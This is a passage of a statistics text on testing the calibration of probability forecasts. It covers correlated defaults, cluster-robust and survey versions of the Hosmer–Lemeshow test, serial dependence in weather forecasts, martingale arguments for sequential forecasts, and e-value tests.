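| Independent | 0.1% to 0.6% | 5.9% | 8.8% | 16.4% | 21.8% |
| Independent | 1% to 6% | 7.7% | 6.0% | 63.4% | 62.6% |
| Correlated | 0.1% to 0.6% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 13.2% |
| Correlated | 1% to 6% | 6.2% | 10.8% | 14.2% | 24.0% |

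Blochwitz and colleagues concluded that the traffic-lights test is more powerful and the normal test slightly more robust, and suggested using both. The advantage in power is doubtful, though, because in both correlated scenarios each test rejected wrong forecasts about twice as often as correct ones. The traffic-lights test mostly just rejected more forecasts of both kinds. At the 2.5 percent level, the normal test detected more of the wrong forecasts than the traffic-lights test for the correlated high forecasts (9.2 percent against 6.7 percent), but it also rejected more of the correct ones.

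The bigger difference is between the rows. For the high forecasts, correlation reduced the power of the normal test from 63 to 14 percent. Because two such different tests performed similarly, Blochwitz and colleagues suspected that new methods might not bring much improvement. That is plausible for a fixed number of years, since each year supplies only one draw of the economy.

### When one year resembles the next

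Both tests assume independent years. The simulated serial correlation of 20 percent is a mild violation compared with the 40 and 80 percent that Casellina and colleagues considered.

Persistence harms the normal test in two ways. It makes the average of the five years more variable. It also makes the years resemble one another, so the estimated variance is too low. If the yearly default rates have the serial correlation in the first column, then for five years:

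| Serial correlation | True variance of the average, relative to independence | Estimated variance, relative to independence | True divided by estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.38 | 0.91 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 1.89 | 0.78 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 3.62 | 0.34 | 10.5 |

We can therefore infer little from the simulated sizes about a portfolio with strong persistence. Collecting more years of data does not solve the problem, because the ratio in the last column levels off at about 2.3 when the serial correlation is 40 percent and at 9 when it is 80 percent.

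Merging neighboring years into longer clusters helps a little. If the serial correlation is 40 percent, the averages of adjacent two-year blocks still have a correlation of 28 percent, and the tester has half as many clusters.

### Hospitals, districts and other clusters

For clusters other than years, the tester first calculates a weighted residual sum for each cluster,

U_c = Σ wᵢ(Yᵢ − pᵢ),

where the sum runs over the cases in cluster c. The weights can be those of the pooled binomial test or the Spiegelhalter test. If the forecasts are right, every U_c has an expected value of zero. The spread of the U_c values includes the effect of all the covariances within clusters, so the tester can apply the formula of the normal test to them. Statisticians call a variance estimated in this way cluster-robust.

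Suppose six hospitals each have 100 patients with a 10 percent forecast of death, and the hospitals record 19, 8, 15, 9, 16 and 11 deaths. That is 78 deaths, compared with an expected 60. If the deaths are independent, z is 2.45 and the two-sided p-value is 1.4 percent. The differences between observed and expected deaths at the six hospitals are 9, −2, 5, −1, 6 and 1, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 4.3. The cluster-robust statistic is 3/(4.3/√6) = 1.69, and the t distribution with five degrees of freedom gives a two-sided p-value of 15 percent.

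Resampling is an alternative to the t distribution. A cluster bootstrap preserves the correlation within each hospital by drawing whole hospitals at random, with replacement, and it recalculates the average each time. To obtain a p-value, the tester first subtracts the average from each hospital's total so that the resampled data obey the null hypothesis. With six hospitals, the variance of the resampled averages is a sixth too low.

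The wild bootstrap instead flips the signs of the cluster totals at random. Six totals have 64 patterns of signs, and 14 of them give a sum of at least 18 or at most −18, so the p-value is 22 percent. This method assumes that an excess and a shortfall of the same size are equally likely, which describes rare events poorly. With five clusters, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 6.25 percent, so the test cannot reject at the 5 percent level.

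A small number of clusters costs power even when the method has the right size. Suppose the forecasts are wrong by an amount that shifts each cluster total by one standard deviation. If the totals follow a normal distribution, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level detects this error about as often as follows:

| Clusters | Standard deviation known | Standard deviation estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 32% |
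| 5 | 72% | 58% |
| 10 | 94% | 90% |

The gap between the columns is the loss from not knowing the correlation. This loss is large with three clusters and small with ten. With three clusters, assuming a value for the correlation could be worth the risk of error, because it can hardly be estimated from the data.

Adding cases to the same clusters helps only up to a point. If outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of δ, C clusters contain no more information than C/δ independent cases, however large the clusters are. The spread of the hospital totals implies a δ of about 1.1 percent, so the six hospitals could never provide more information than about 550 independent patients. Very unequal clusters make the problem worse. If one hospital treats half of all patients, its total dominates the sum, and the test behaves as if there were only two or three clusters.

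The tester also has to choose the right clusters. In a forecasting tournament, for example, the outcomes of questions about inflation, interest rates and an election in the same country may share a cause, even if the organizers list the questions under separate topics. If the clusters are too narrow, they will still be correlated with each other, but making them too broad may leave too few for a reliable test.

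### Hosmer–Lemeshow tests for clustered and survey data

A Hosmer–Lemeshow test has one residual total for each group of forecasts, and a cluster can contribute cases to several groups. The clustered version therefore has to estimate the covariances between the groups as well as their variances. Each cluster supplies a list of g totals, one for each group, and the tester calculates the average list M and its estimated covariance matrix S. The statistic

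W = Mᵀ S⁻¹ M

takes the place of H. It equals the sum of the squared group z values if the groups are uncorrelated, and otherwise adjusts for groups that move together.

For forecasts made in advance, W approximately follows a chi-square distribution with g degrees of freedom when there are many clusters. With fewer clusters, the tester multiplies W by (C − g)/(g(C − 1)) and compares the result with an F distribution with g and C − g degrees of freedom. For ten groups, the 5 percent cut-off for W is 18.3 under the chi-square distribution. Under the F distribution, it is about 20 with 200 clusters and about 57 with 20 clusters. With ten clusters or fewer, W cannot be computed because S has no inverse.

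With 20 clusters, it is therefore better to use fewer groups, or to replace the groups with the pooled and Spiegelhalter sums. The cut-off for two sums is 7.5 instead of 6.0, so having few clusters weakens the test much less.

Survey data have the same problem, because many health surveys first sample districts and then interview people within them, and people in the same district tend to be alike. Each respondent also has a sampling weight, the number of people in the population whom the respondent represents. Treating these weights as counts of people interviewed would greatly inflate H.

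Archer, Lemeshow and Hosmer (2007), in *Goodness-of-fit tests for logistic regression models*, address this problem for surveys with complex sampling designs. The usual solution for a fitted logistic regression is the F-adjusted mean residual test. It sorts respondents by forecast into ten groups of equal total weight and calculates the weighted average residual in each. It then estimates the covariances of these averages from the differences between districts and uses an F distribution, much as above. It uses nine degrees of freedom for the ten groups because the weighted residuals of a fitted model must sum to zero.

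### Weather forecasts several days ahead

Daily weather forecasts do not divide neatly into clusters. A forecast issued on Monday for Thursday and one issued on Tuesday for Friday can both miss a storm that starts to form on Wednesday, so their errors are correlated. Errors in forecasts for days a month apart are almost uncorrelated.

Much of the work on this problem concerns forecast scores. Daniel Wilks showed in 2010 that ignoring serial dependence makes estimates of forecast skill based on the Brier score look more certain than they are, and proposed using a smaller effective number of forecasts. Jarman and Smith (2018), in *Quantifying the predictability of a predictand*, extended this to forecasts of continuous quantities and a logarithmic score. They simulated a chaotic system and averaged the scores of 128 successive forecasts in blocks of 16. The block averages had a variance of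 0.15, compared with 0.05 after they shuffled the scores. By these figures, 16 successive forecasts give about as much information about the average score as five independent ones, although eight blocks are too few for a precise ratio.

Jarman and Smith also found that correlation between successive outcomes is neither necessary nor sufficient for correlation between successive scores. A calibration tester should likewise check for correlation in the residuals rather than in the outcomes. A long wet spell makes the outcomes highly correlated, but if the forecasts predicted it, the residuals may show no pattern.

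Lahiri and Yang (2016), in *Asymptotic variance of Brier (skill) score in the presence of serial correlation*, derived variances for the Brier score that allow for weak serial correlation, and found that the conventional variances were too small for the economic forecasts they examined. These variances describe the uncertainty of the score itself. The Spiegelhalter test subtracts the expected score first, so shifts between easy and difficult periods do not affect it if the forecasts reflect them, but correlated residuals still distort it.

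Bröcker (2021), in *Testing the reliability of forecasting systems*, deals with calibration directly. For a yes-or-no event, the test uses the standardized residual rₖ = (Yₖ − pₖ)/√(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) for each day k. Suppose the forecaster issues each forecast L days ahead and knows all outcomes up to that day. Residuals at least L days apart are then uncorrelated if the forecasts are right, because the later forecast has already taken the earlier outcome into account. Only the covariances at shorter distances remain, and the variance of Σrₖ/√n is approximately

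(1/n) Σ rₖ² + (2/n) Σ rₖ(rₖ₊₁ + … + rₖ₊L₋₁).

The first term is the variance without correlation, and the second adds the covariances between forecasts whose lead times overlap. This estimate doesn't need clusters, but it requires a long record with stable patterns of dependence. In a short record, the second term can be so negative that the estimated variance falls below zero.

Bröcker tried the method on an artificial rainfall model that switches between dry, normal and wet climates. The forecasts gave correct probabilities for three categories of monthly rainfall, four months ahead. In 1,000 simulated records of 600 months, a test that ignored the correlation produced p-values that were too small and so rejected correct forecasts too often. When the test included the extra covariances, the p-values had the right distribution.

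Bröcker also tested real five-day temperature forecasts from 2010 and 2011 for a station near Bremen, again with three categories. The p-value was 17 percent for all 730 days together and 58 percent with cold, medium and warm weather situations treated separately, so neither test gave clear evidence of miscalibration.

The amount of data a test needs grows quickly with the number of groups. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue (2020), in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, examined forecasts that each consist of 50 alternative temperature predictions. If such forecasts are reliable, the observed temperature is equally likely to fall at any of the 51 positions among the sorted predictions. Splitting the days into three types of weather gives 153 counts, and a test that allows for their correlations would have to estimate more than 11,000 covariances.

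One study used five-day-ahead forecasts for 361 winter days at each of six European stations. Dividing the number of days by the lead time gave a rough and pessimistic estimate of about 72 independent days. The study therefore reduced the counts for each type of weather to two numbers, one for a tilt and one for a U shape, which left 21 variances and covariances to estimate. Even then, it put the relative error of the estimated covariance matrix at about 25 percent.

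The reduced test could still find errors. At Beauvais in France, the p-value was about 23 percent for all days together but close to 1 percent when the test separated cold, medium and warm days, because the forecasts tended to be too low in warm conditions. The forecasts passed both versions of the test at Sankt Peter-Ording on the German coast and failed both at the other four stations.

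## Forecasts made one after another, where independence is not needed

Suppose someone estimates 100 unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. For each, she states a median, a value she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. She then looks up the answers, and 80 of them are above her medians. If each answer independently had a 50% chance of being above her median, the probability of 80 or more would be about one in two billion.

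Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) takes this puzzle from a 1977 paper by Harrison, who solved it by giving up independence. The quantities are unrelated, but the same person estimated them all, and she may tend to guess too low. Suppose she thinks her habits are equally likely to put 80 percent or 20 percent of the answers above her medians. Each median is still correct given what she knows, because the average of 80 and 20 percent is 50 percent. But any two of the events now have a correlation of 0.36, and the probability that 80 or more answers exceed their medians is about 28 percent.

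### What feedback changes

Harrison's solution works only if the forecaster states all her medians before she sees any answers. If she learns each answer before stating the next median, a run of high answers should lead her to raise her medians. If she does this properly, the next answer has a 50 percent chance of being above its median whatever happened before, so the 100 events are independent and a result of 80 out of 100 is again almost impossible.

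Dawid extends this to forecasts of any probability. He considers a set of days chosen by a rule that uses only what the forecaster knows before each day's outcome, such as "all days after a rainy day". If the set keeps growing, a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability must be certain that the difference between the frequency of the event and the average forecast on those days will shrink to zero. Dawid found this disturbing, because it means she cannot doubt that she will be calibrated in the long run, however badly she has done so far. Joseph Kadane replied in a published comment that the theorem requires forecasters to specify in advance how they would react to all possible future information, which nobody could do.

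Dawid advised forecasters to treat their own probabilities as a provisional model, and to revise or replace them if an event occurs that is nearly impossible under that model. He noted that this is close to ordinary hypothesis testing.

### Why the errors are uncorrelated

The same argument lets a tester drop the independence assumption. The null hypothesis becomes

pᵢ = P(Yᵢ = 1 | everything known before outcome i, including all earlier outcomes).

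Let rᵢ = Yᵢ − pᵢ be the error in case i, and let j be a later case. By the time the forecaster issues pⱼ, the error rᵢ is already known, so

E(rᵢrⱼ | everything known before outcome j) = rᵢ E(rⱼ | everything known before outcome j) = 0.

Averaging over everything that might be known gives cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) = 0.

The outcomes can still be strongly correlated. Suppose it rains on 70 percent of days after a wet day and on 20 percent of days after a dry one. It rains on 40 percent of days overall, and the correlation between successive days is 0.5. A forecaster who announces 70 or 20 percent, depending on yesterday's weather, has uncorrelated errors, and the pooled binomial test has the right size. Another forecaster announces 40 percent every day. These forecasts are calibrated too, but their errors are as correlated as the weather. Over a long record, this correlation triples the variance of the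 summed errors, and a two-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects the forecasts about 26 percent of the time.

Sequential testing replaces the independence assumption with a stronger claim about the forecasts. A rejection can mean that the forecasts are miscalibrated or that the forecaster made poor use of earlier outcomes.

### The normal approximation and its conditions

A martingale is a running total whose next change always has an expected value of zero, and its steps are called martingale differences. The errors of sequential forecasts are martingale differences, and they remain so if the tester multiplies each error by a weight wᵢ fixed before outcome i. Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid used this in 1993 to show that, whatever the dependence between the events, the weighted sum of errors approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples when divided, as before,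 by the standard deviation it would have if the events were independent.

The pooled binomial and Spiegelhalter tests both qualify, because their weights, 1 and 1 − 2pᵢ, are fixed once the forecast is issued. Other weights can test whether the forecaster used particular information. For example, a weight of 1 after wet days and 0 after dry ones would quickly expose the forecaster who always says 40 percent, because it rains on 70 percent of the days that follow a wet day.

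The approximation requires the variance Σ wᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to keep growing as cases accumulate, so the forecasts must not approach 0 or 100 percent too fast. It also requires that no single case dominate the sum, which holds for these two tests because their weights never exceed 1 in size. Lai and colleagues' version also requires the average variance per case to settle at a fixed positive value. This requirement can fail if early outcomes determine how hard the later events are to predict.

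Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, describe a way around the last condition. The tester chooses a total variance B in advance, continues until Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) first exceeds B, and divides the sum of the errors by √B. With B = 36, this takes about 400 forecasts of 10 percent or about 145 forecasts of 50 percent. They also stress that the result depends only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes, so the tester doesn't need to know how the forecaster produced her forecasts or what she would have said if the outcomes had been different.

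The Hosmer–Lemeshow test also works for sequential forecasts if the tester fixes the group boundaries in advance. Each case belongs to only one group, so the error totals of different groups are uncorrelated. Dawid and Vovk treat such totals as independent in large samples, as the chi-square distribution of H requires. Deciles calculated at the end do not strictly qualify, because an early case's group then depends on later forecasts, which may depend on that case's outcome.

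These results show that the Spiegelhalter test does not need independent forecasts, contrary to one of Lai and colleagues' criticisms. Besides objecting to a null hypothesis of perfect forecasts, they write that the test implicitly assumes independent forecasts, which is unrealistic because forecasters learn from earlier outcomes. But their own first theorem gives each error the weight L(1, p) − L(0, p), where L is the score for a forecast p. For the Brier score this is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, the Spiegelhalter weight. If the forecasts are correct, their theorem therefore justifies the Spiegelhalter test for forecasts that depend on earlier outcomes. Their criticism applies at most to the original derivation, which assumed independent outcomes.

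### Forecasts issued in one batch

The proof fails if the forecaster issued pⱼ before outcome i was known. A bank that sets all its PDs in January is like the person who stated 100 medians before seeing any answers. One unexpected event can affect many of its errors at once, and the variance inflation for correlated defaults applies in full.

The martingale argument still helps across years. If each January's PDs take proper account of all earlier defaults, the yearly error totals are uncorrelated, even if default rates persist from one year to the next. Tests on yearly results then don't need independent years, although they still need enough years. The argument doesn't help with the PDs that banks report to European supervisors, because those are long-run averages, which hardly respond to last year's defaults.

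### Horizons that overlap

Forecasts made one after another can cover overlapping periods. Suppose a region has a small earthquake on 5 percent of days, independently of all other days. Every day a forecaster gives a 30 percent probability of at least one earthquake in the next seven days. Nobody could do better, but a single earthquake makes seven successive forecasts come true. The variance of the number of forecasts that come true is therefore about 6.6 times what it would be under independence, and the pooled test at the 5 percent level rejects these perfect forecasts about 45 percent of the time.

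One remedy is Bröcker's variance estimate, which adds the covariances between overlapping forecasts. Another is to test only every seventh forecast, so that the outcome of each is known before the next is made. This discards six sevenths of the cases but very little information, because with a variance inflation of 6.6, seven overlapping forecasts contain hardly more information than one separate forecast.

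The tester must choose the starting day in advance. Starting on each of the seven weekdays gives seven valid tests, but picking the most striking result would produce too many false rejections.

### Repeated forecasts of the same event

Election forecasters often update the probability of a single event every day. Suppose a forecaster says 50 percent on each of the 100 days before an election. A pooled test that counts these forecasts as 100 cases has a total error of +50 or −50 and a standard deviation of 5, so z is +10 or −10 whoever wins.

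Suppose p₁ and p₂ are an earlier and a later forecast of the same event, and both are correct given what was known at the time. The covariance of their errors is then the expected value of p₂(1 − p₂), which is also the variance of the later error, so the repeated forecasts provide little new evidence about calibration. A tester can use one forecast per event, such as the one issued 30 days before each election, if the elections come one after another.

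Revisions to the forecasts can also be tested, because correct forecasts of one event form a martingale, which means that revisions should average zero given everything known before them. For example, a forecaster who says 30 percent today but expects to say 40 percent tomorrow should already say 40 percent.

This is hard to check with a single event. A forecast that rises by half a point a day from 30 to 80 percent can be correct, even though it looks as if the forecaster is reacting too slowly. Suppose that each day there is a small chance of news that rules the event out, and that the forecast rises slightly when no such news arrives. A correct forecaster would then produce this steady rise 37.5 percent of the time, and the forecast would otherwise drop to zero before reaching 80 percent.

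*Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) proposes a test that assumes nothing about the size or pattern of the revisions. It uses each later forecast to create an artificial outcome for the one before it. If today's forecast is 30 percent and tomorrow's is 40 percent, a computer draws an event with a probability of 40 percent and pairs it with the 30 percent forecast. If the forecasts form a martingale, the drawn event has a probability of 30 percent given everything known today. The last forecast is paired with the real outcome. Wilkinson and Ferro prove that the forecasts are a martingale if and only if these pairs behave like correct sequential forecasts.

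For a yes-or-no event, a weighted residual sum could be calculated directly from the pairs of forecasts and outcomes. Wilkinson and Ferro cover forecasts of any quantity, so they convert each pair into a position between 0 and 1, called a probability integral transform value. With a forecast p, the position is a random point between 0 and 1 − p if the event does not happen, and between 1 − p and 1 if it does. If the forecasts are correct, the positions are independent and spread evenly, which a standard test of uniformity can check.

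Three constructed examples show which errors the positions reveal. In two of them, a forecaster predicts the sum of several random steps, which she sees one at a time. In the first, she dislikes changing her mind and moves only halfway from her last forecast to the best current estimate. The positions reveal this error because her earlier forecasts help to predict them. In the second, she thinks the steps vary twice as much as they do. Her average forecast is correct at every stage, so checking the revisions to the average finds no error, but the positions cluster around the middle.

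This clustering is weak until the last few forecasts. On a scale where correct forecasts have a variance of 1, a ten-step sequence has a variance of 0.925 for the first pair, 0.625 for the last artificial outcome and 0.25 for the real one. The third example is a sequence of three wrong forecasts whose error does not show up in the positions of successive pairs, but does when the middle forecast is left out.

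Wilkinson and Ferro describe the test as mainly a check on internal consistency. If someone tested a good series of election forecasts against the result of an unrelated football match, only the last position would change, so the test would probably not reject. A tester therefore also needs to compare forecasts of many events with their real outcomes.

The artificial outcomes also add noise. For the forecast that rises from 30 to 80 percent, the number of drawn events would exceed the sum of the forecasts by only half an event on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. Even if slow reactions did cause the rise, the test would need many such sequences to detect this.

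### E-values and checking after every outcome

The normal approximation assumes that the tester decides when to stop without looking at the results. Someone who tests correct forecasts at five evenly spaced times, each time at the 5 percent level, has about a 14 percent chance of rejecting them at least once. With ten checks the chance is about 19 percent, and with unlimited checks a rejection is certain eventually.

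E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that it reaches 20 is therefore at most 1/20, so a test that rejects at 20 or more has a size of at most 5 percent. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, though usually a larger one than an ordinary test gives.

For a single forecast p, the tester chooses an alternative probability q before the outcome and calculates

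E = q/p if the event happens, and E = (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not.

If p is correct, the expected value of E is p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1. E can be seen as the result of betting one unit of money against the forecaster at the odds implied by the forecast. With a forecast of 10 percent and an alternative of 13 percent, the money grows by 30 percent if the event happens and shrinks by 3.3 percent if it does not.

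The tester bets the whole amount again on the next case, so the e-values multiply. The tester can use all earlier outcomes to choose q. If the forecasts are correct given those outcomes, the tester's capital is a martingale, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 times the starting amount is at most 5 percent. The tester can therefore check after every outcome and stop as soon as the product reaches 20. As before, the events can be dependent, but each outcome has to be known before the next forecast. Dawid and Vovk had already described such a gambler in 1999 and suggested using the reciprocal of the gambler's highest capital as a measure of significance.

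The test's power depends on the choice of q. For the 1,000 invented cases with forecasts of 10, 30 and 60 percent, a tester who happened to choose 13, 34 and 63 percent, the frequencies later observed, would end with an e-value of 41. A tester who chose 15, 40 and 65 percent would end with 0.84, which is no evidence against the forecasts, even though all three guesses were above the forecasts, as the observed frequencies were.

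Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, deal with this by estimating the pattern of errors from earlier outcomes and betting that it will continue. They test forecasts of quantities such as temperature, using the same kind of positions between 0 and 1 as Wilkinson and Ferro. In simulations with 360 cases, e-values with stopping as soon as they reached 20 were better than a standard uniformity test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) at detecting the wrong amount of spread, but worse at detecting forecasts that were too high or too low. When the e-values counted only at the end, they rejected wrong forecasts less often than the ordinary tests.

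Arnold and colleagues also tested forecasts for 22 German weather stations from 2009 to early 2014. The one-day wind forecasts for Schwerin were biased in one direction until the end of 2011 and in the other afterwards. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the forecasts looked almost perfectly calibrated over the whole period. The e-value had passed 10 million by the end of 2011, but it fell close to zero after the change because the test's bets were still based on the old bias. Rejecting the forecasts is still valid, because the size guarantee covers the highest e-value reached at any time.

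Overlapping horizons complicate this method too. For forecasts made h days ahead, Arnold and colleagues divide the cases into h series, multiply the e-values within each and average the products. The average is a valid e-value at a fixed date, but the test is not valid if someone checks the average every day and stops when it reaches 20. One correction averages the highest value that each series has reached so far and requires that average to reach 20 × 2.718 × ln h. For forecasts seven days ahead, this raises the threshold from 20 to about 106.

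### The e-value version of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test

Henzi and colleagues use e-values to replace the groups in the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. They use isotonic regression to estimate how often the event happens at each forecast value. This method finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the forecast rises, and its height at each forecast serves as q.

If the cases have no natural order, a tester could search for an ordering that produces a large e-value. The ideal version of the test therefore averages the e-values over all possible orderings. Henzi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this version detects essentially any kind of miscalibration. But even 20 cases have more than two quintillion orderings, so computing this average is infeasible for a realistic sample. The practical version splits the cases at random into two halves, fits the curve to one half and bets on the other.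 It repeats this for many random splits and averages the e-values, which is valid because an average of e-values is also an e-value.

In simulations with 1,024 to 8,192 cases, the practical test rejected correct forecasts at most 1 percent of the time at the nominal 5 percent level, compared with about 5 percent for the ordinary test. It also has less power against wrong forecasts. A version given the true probabilities instead of an estimate of q came close to the ordinary test, so most of the loss of power comes from estimating the curve on part of the data. Henzi and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because people often use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test on samples so large that it rejects almost any model, but that reason does not apply to a bank with a few dozen defaults.

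Their credit card data from Taiwan illustrate the test's greater stability. For the uncorrected forecasts, the e-value was about 7 × 10²⁸, a clear rejection. For the corrected forecasts, the ordinary test's p-values ranged from 0.00 to 0.91 depending on the choice of groups, while the e-value was 20.04, just above the threshold. A smoother correction, averaged over 100 resampled data sets, lowered the e-value to 6.1.

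The result still depends somewhat on the random splits. With 10,000 splits, repeating the whole procedure gave e-values from about 16 to 27 for the first correction, which correspond to p-values from about 0.06 to 0.04. This range is much narrower than the ordinary test's, but it includes the threshold.

Unlike sequential betting, the split version needs independent cases. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have a PD of 1 percent and a recession raises the default rate to 2.5 percent. The curve fitted to half of the borrowers reflects the higher rate, and the test bets on that rate for the other half, who live through the same recession. The e-value would typically exceed 50, even though the PD may be correct as a long-run average. The credit card data largely avoid this problem because Henzi and colleagues fitted, corrected and tested the forecasts on customers from the same crisis, so the forecasts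 already reflected the high default rate.
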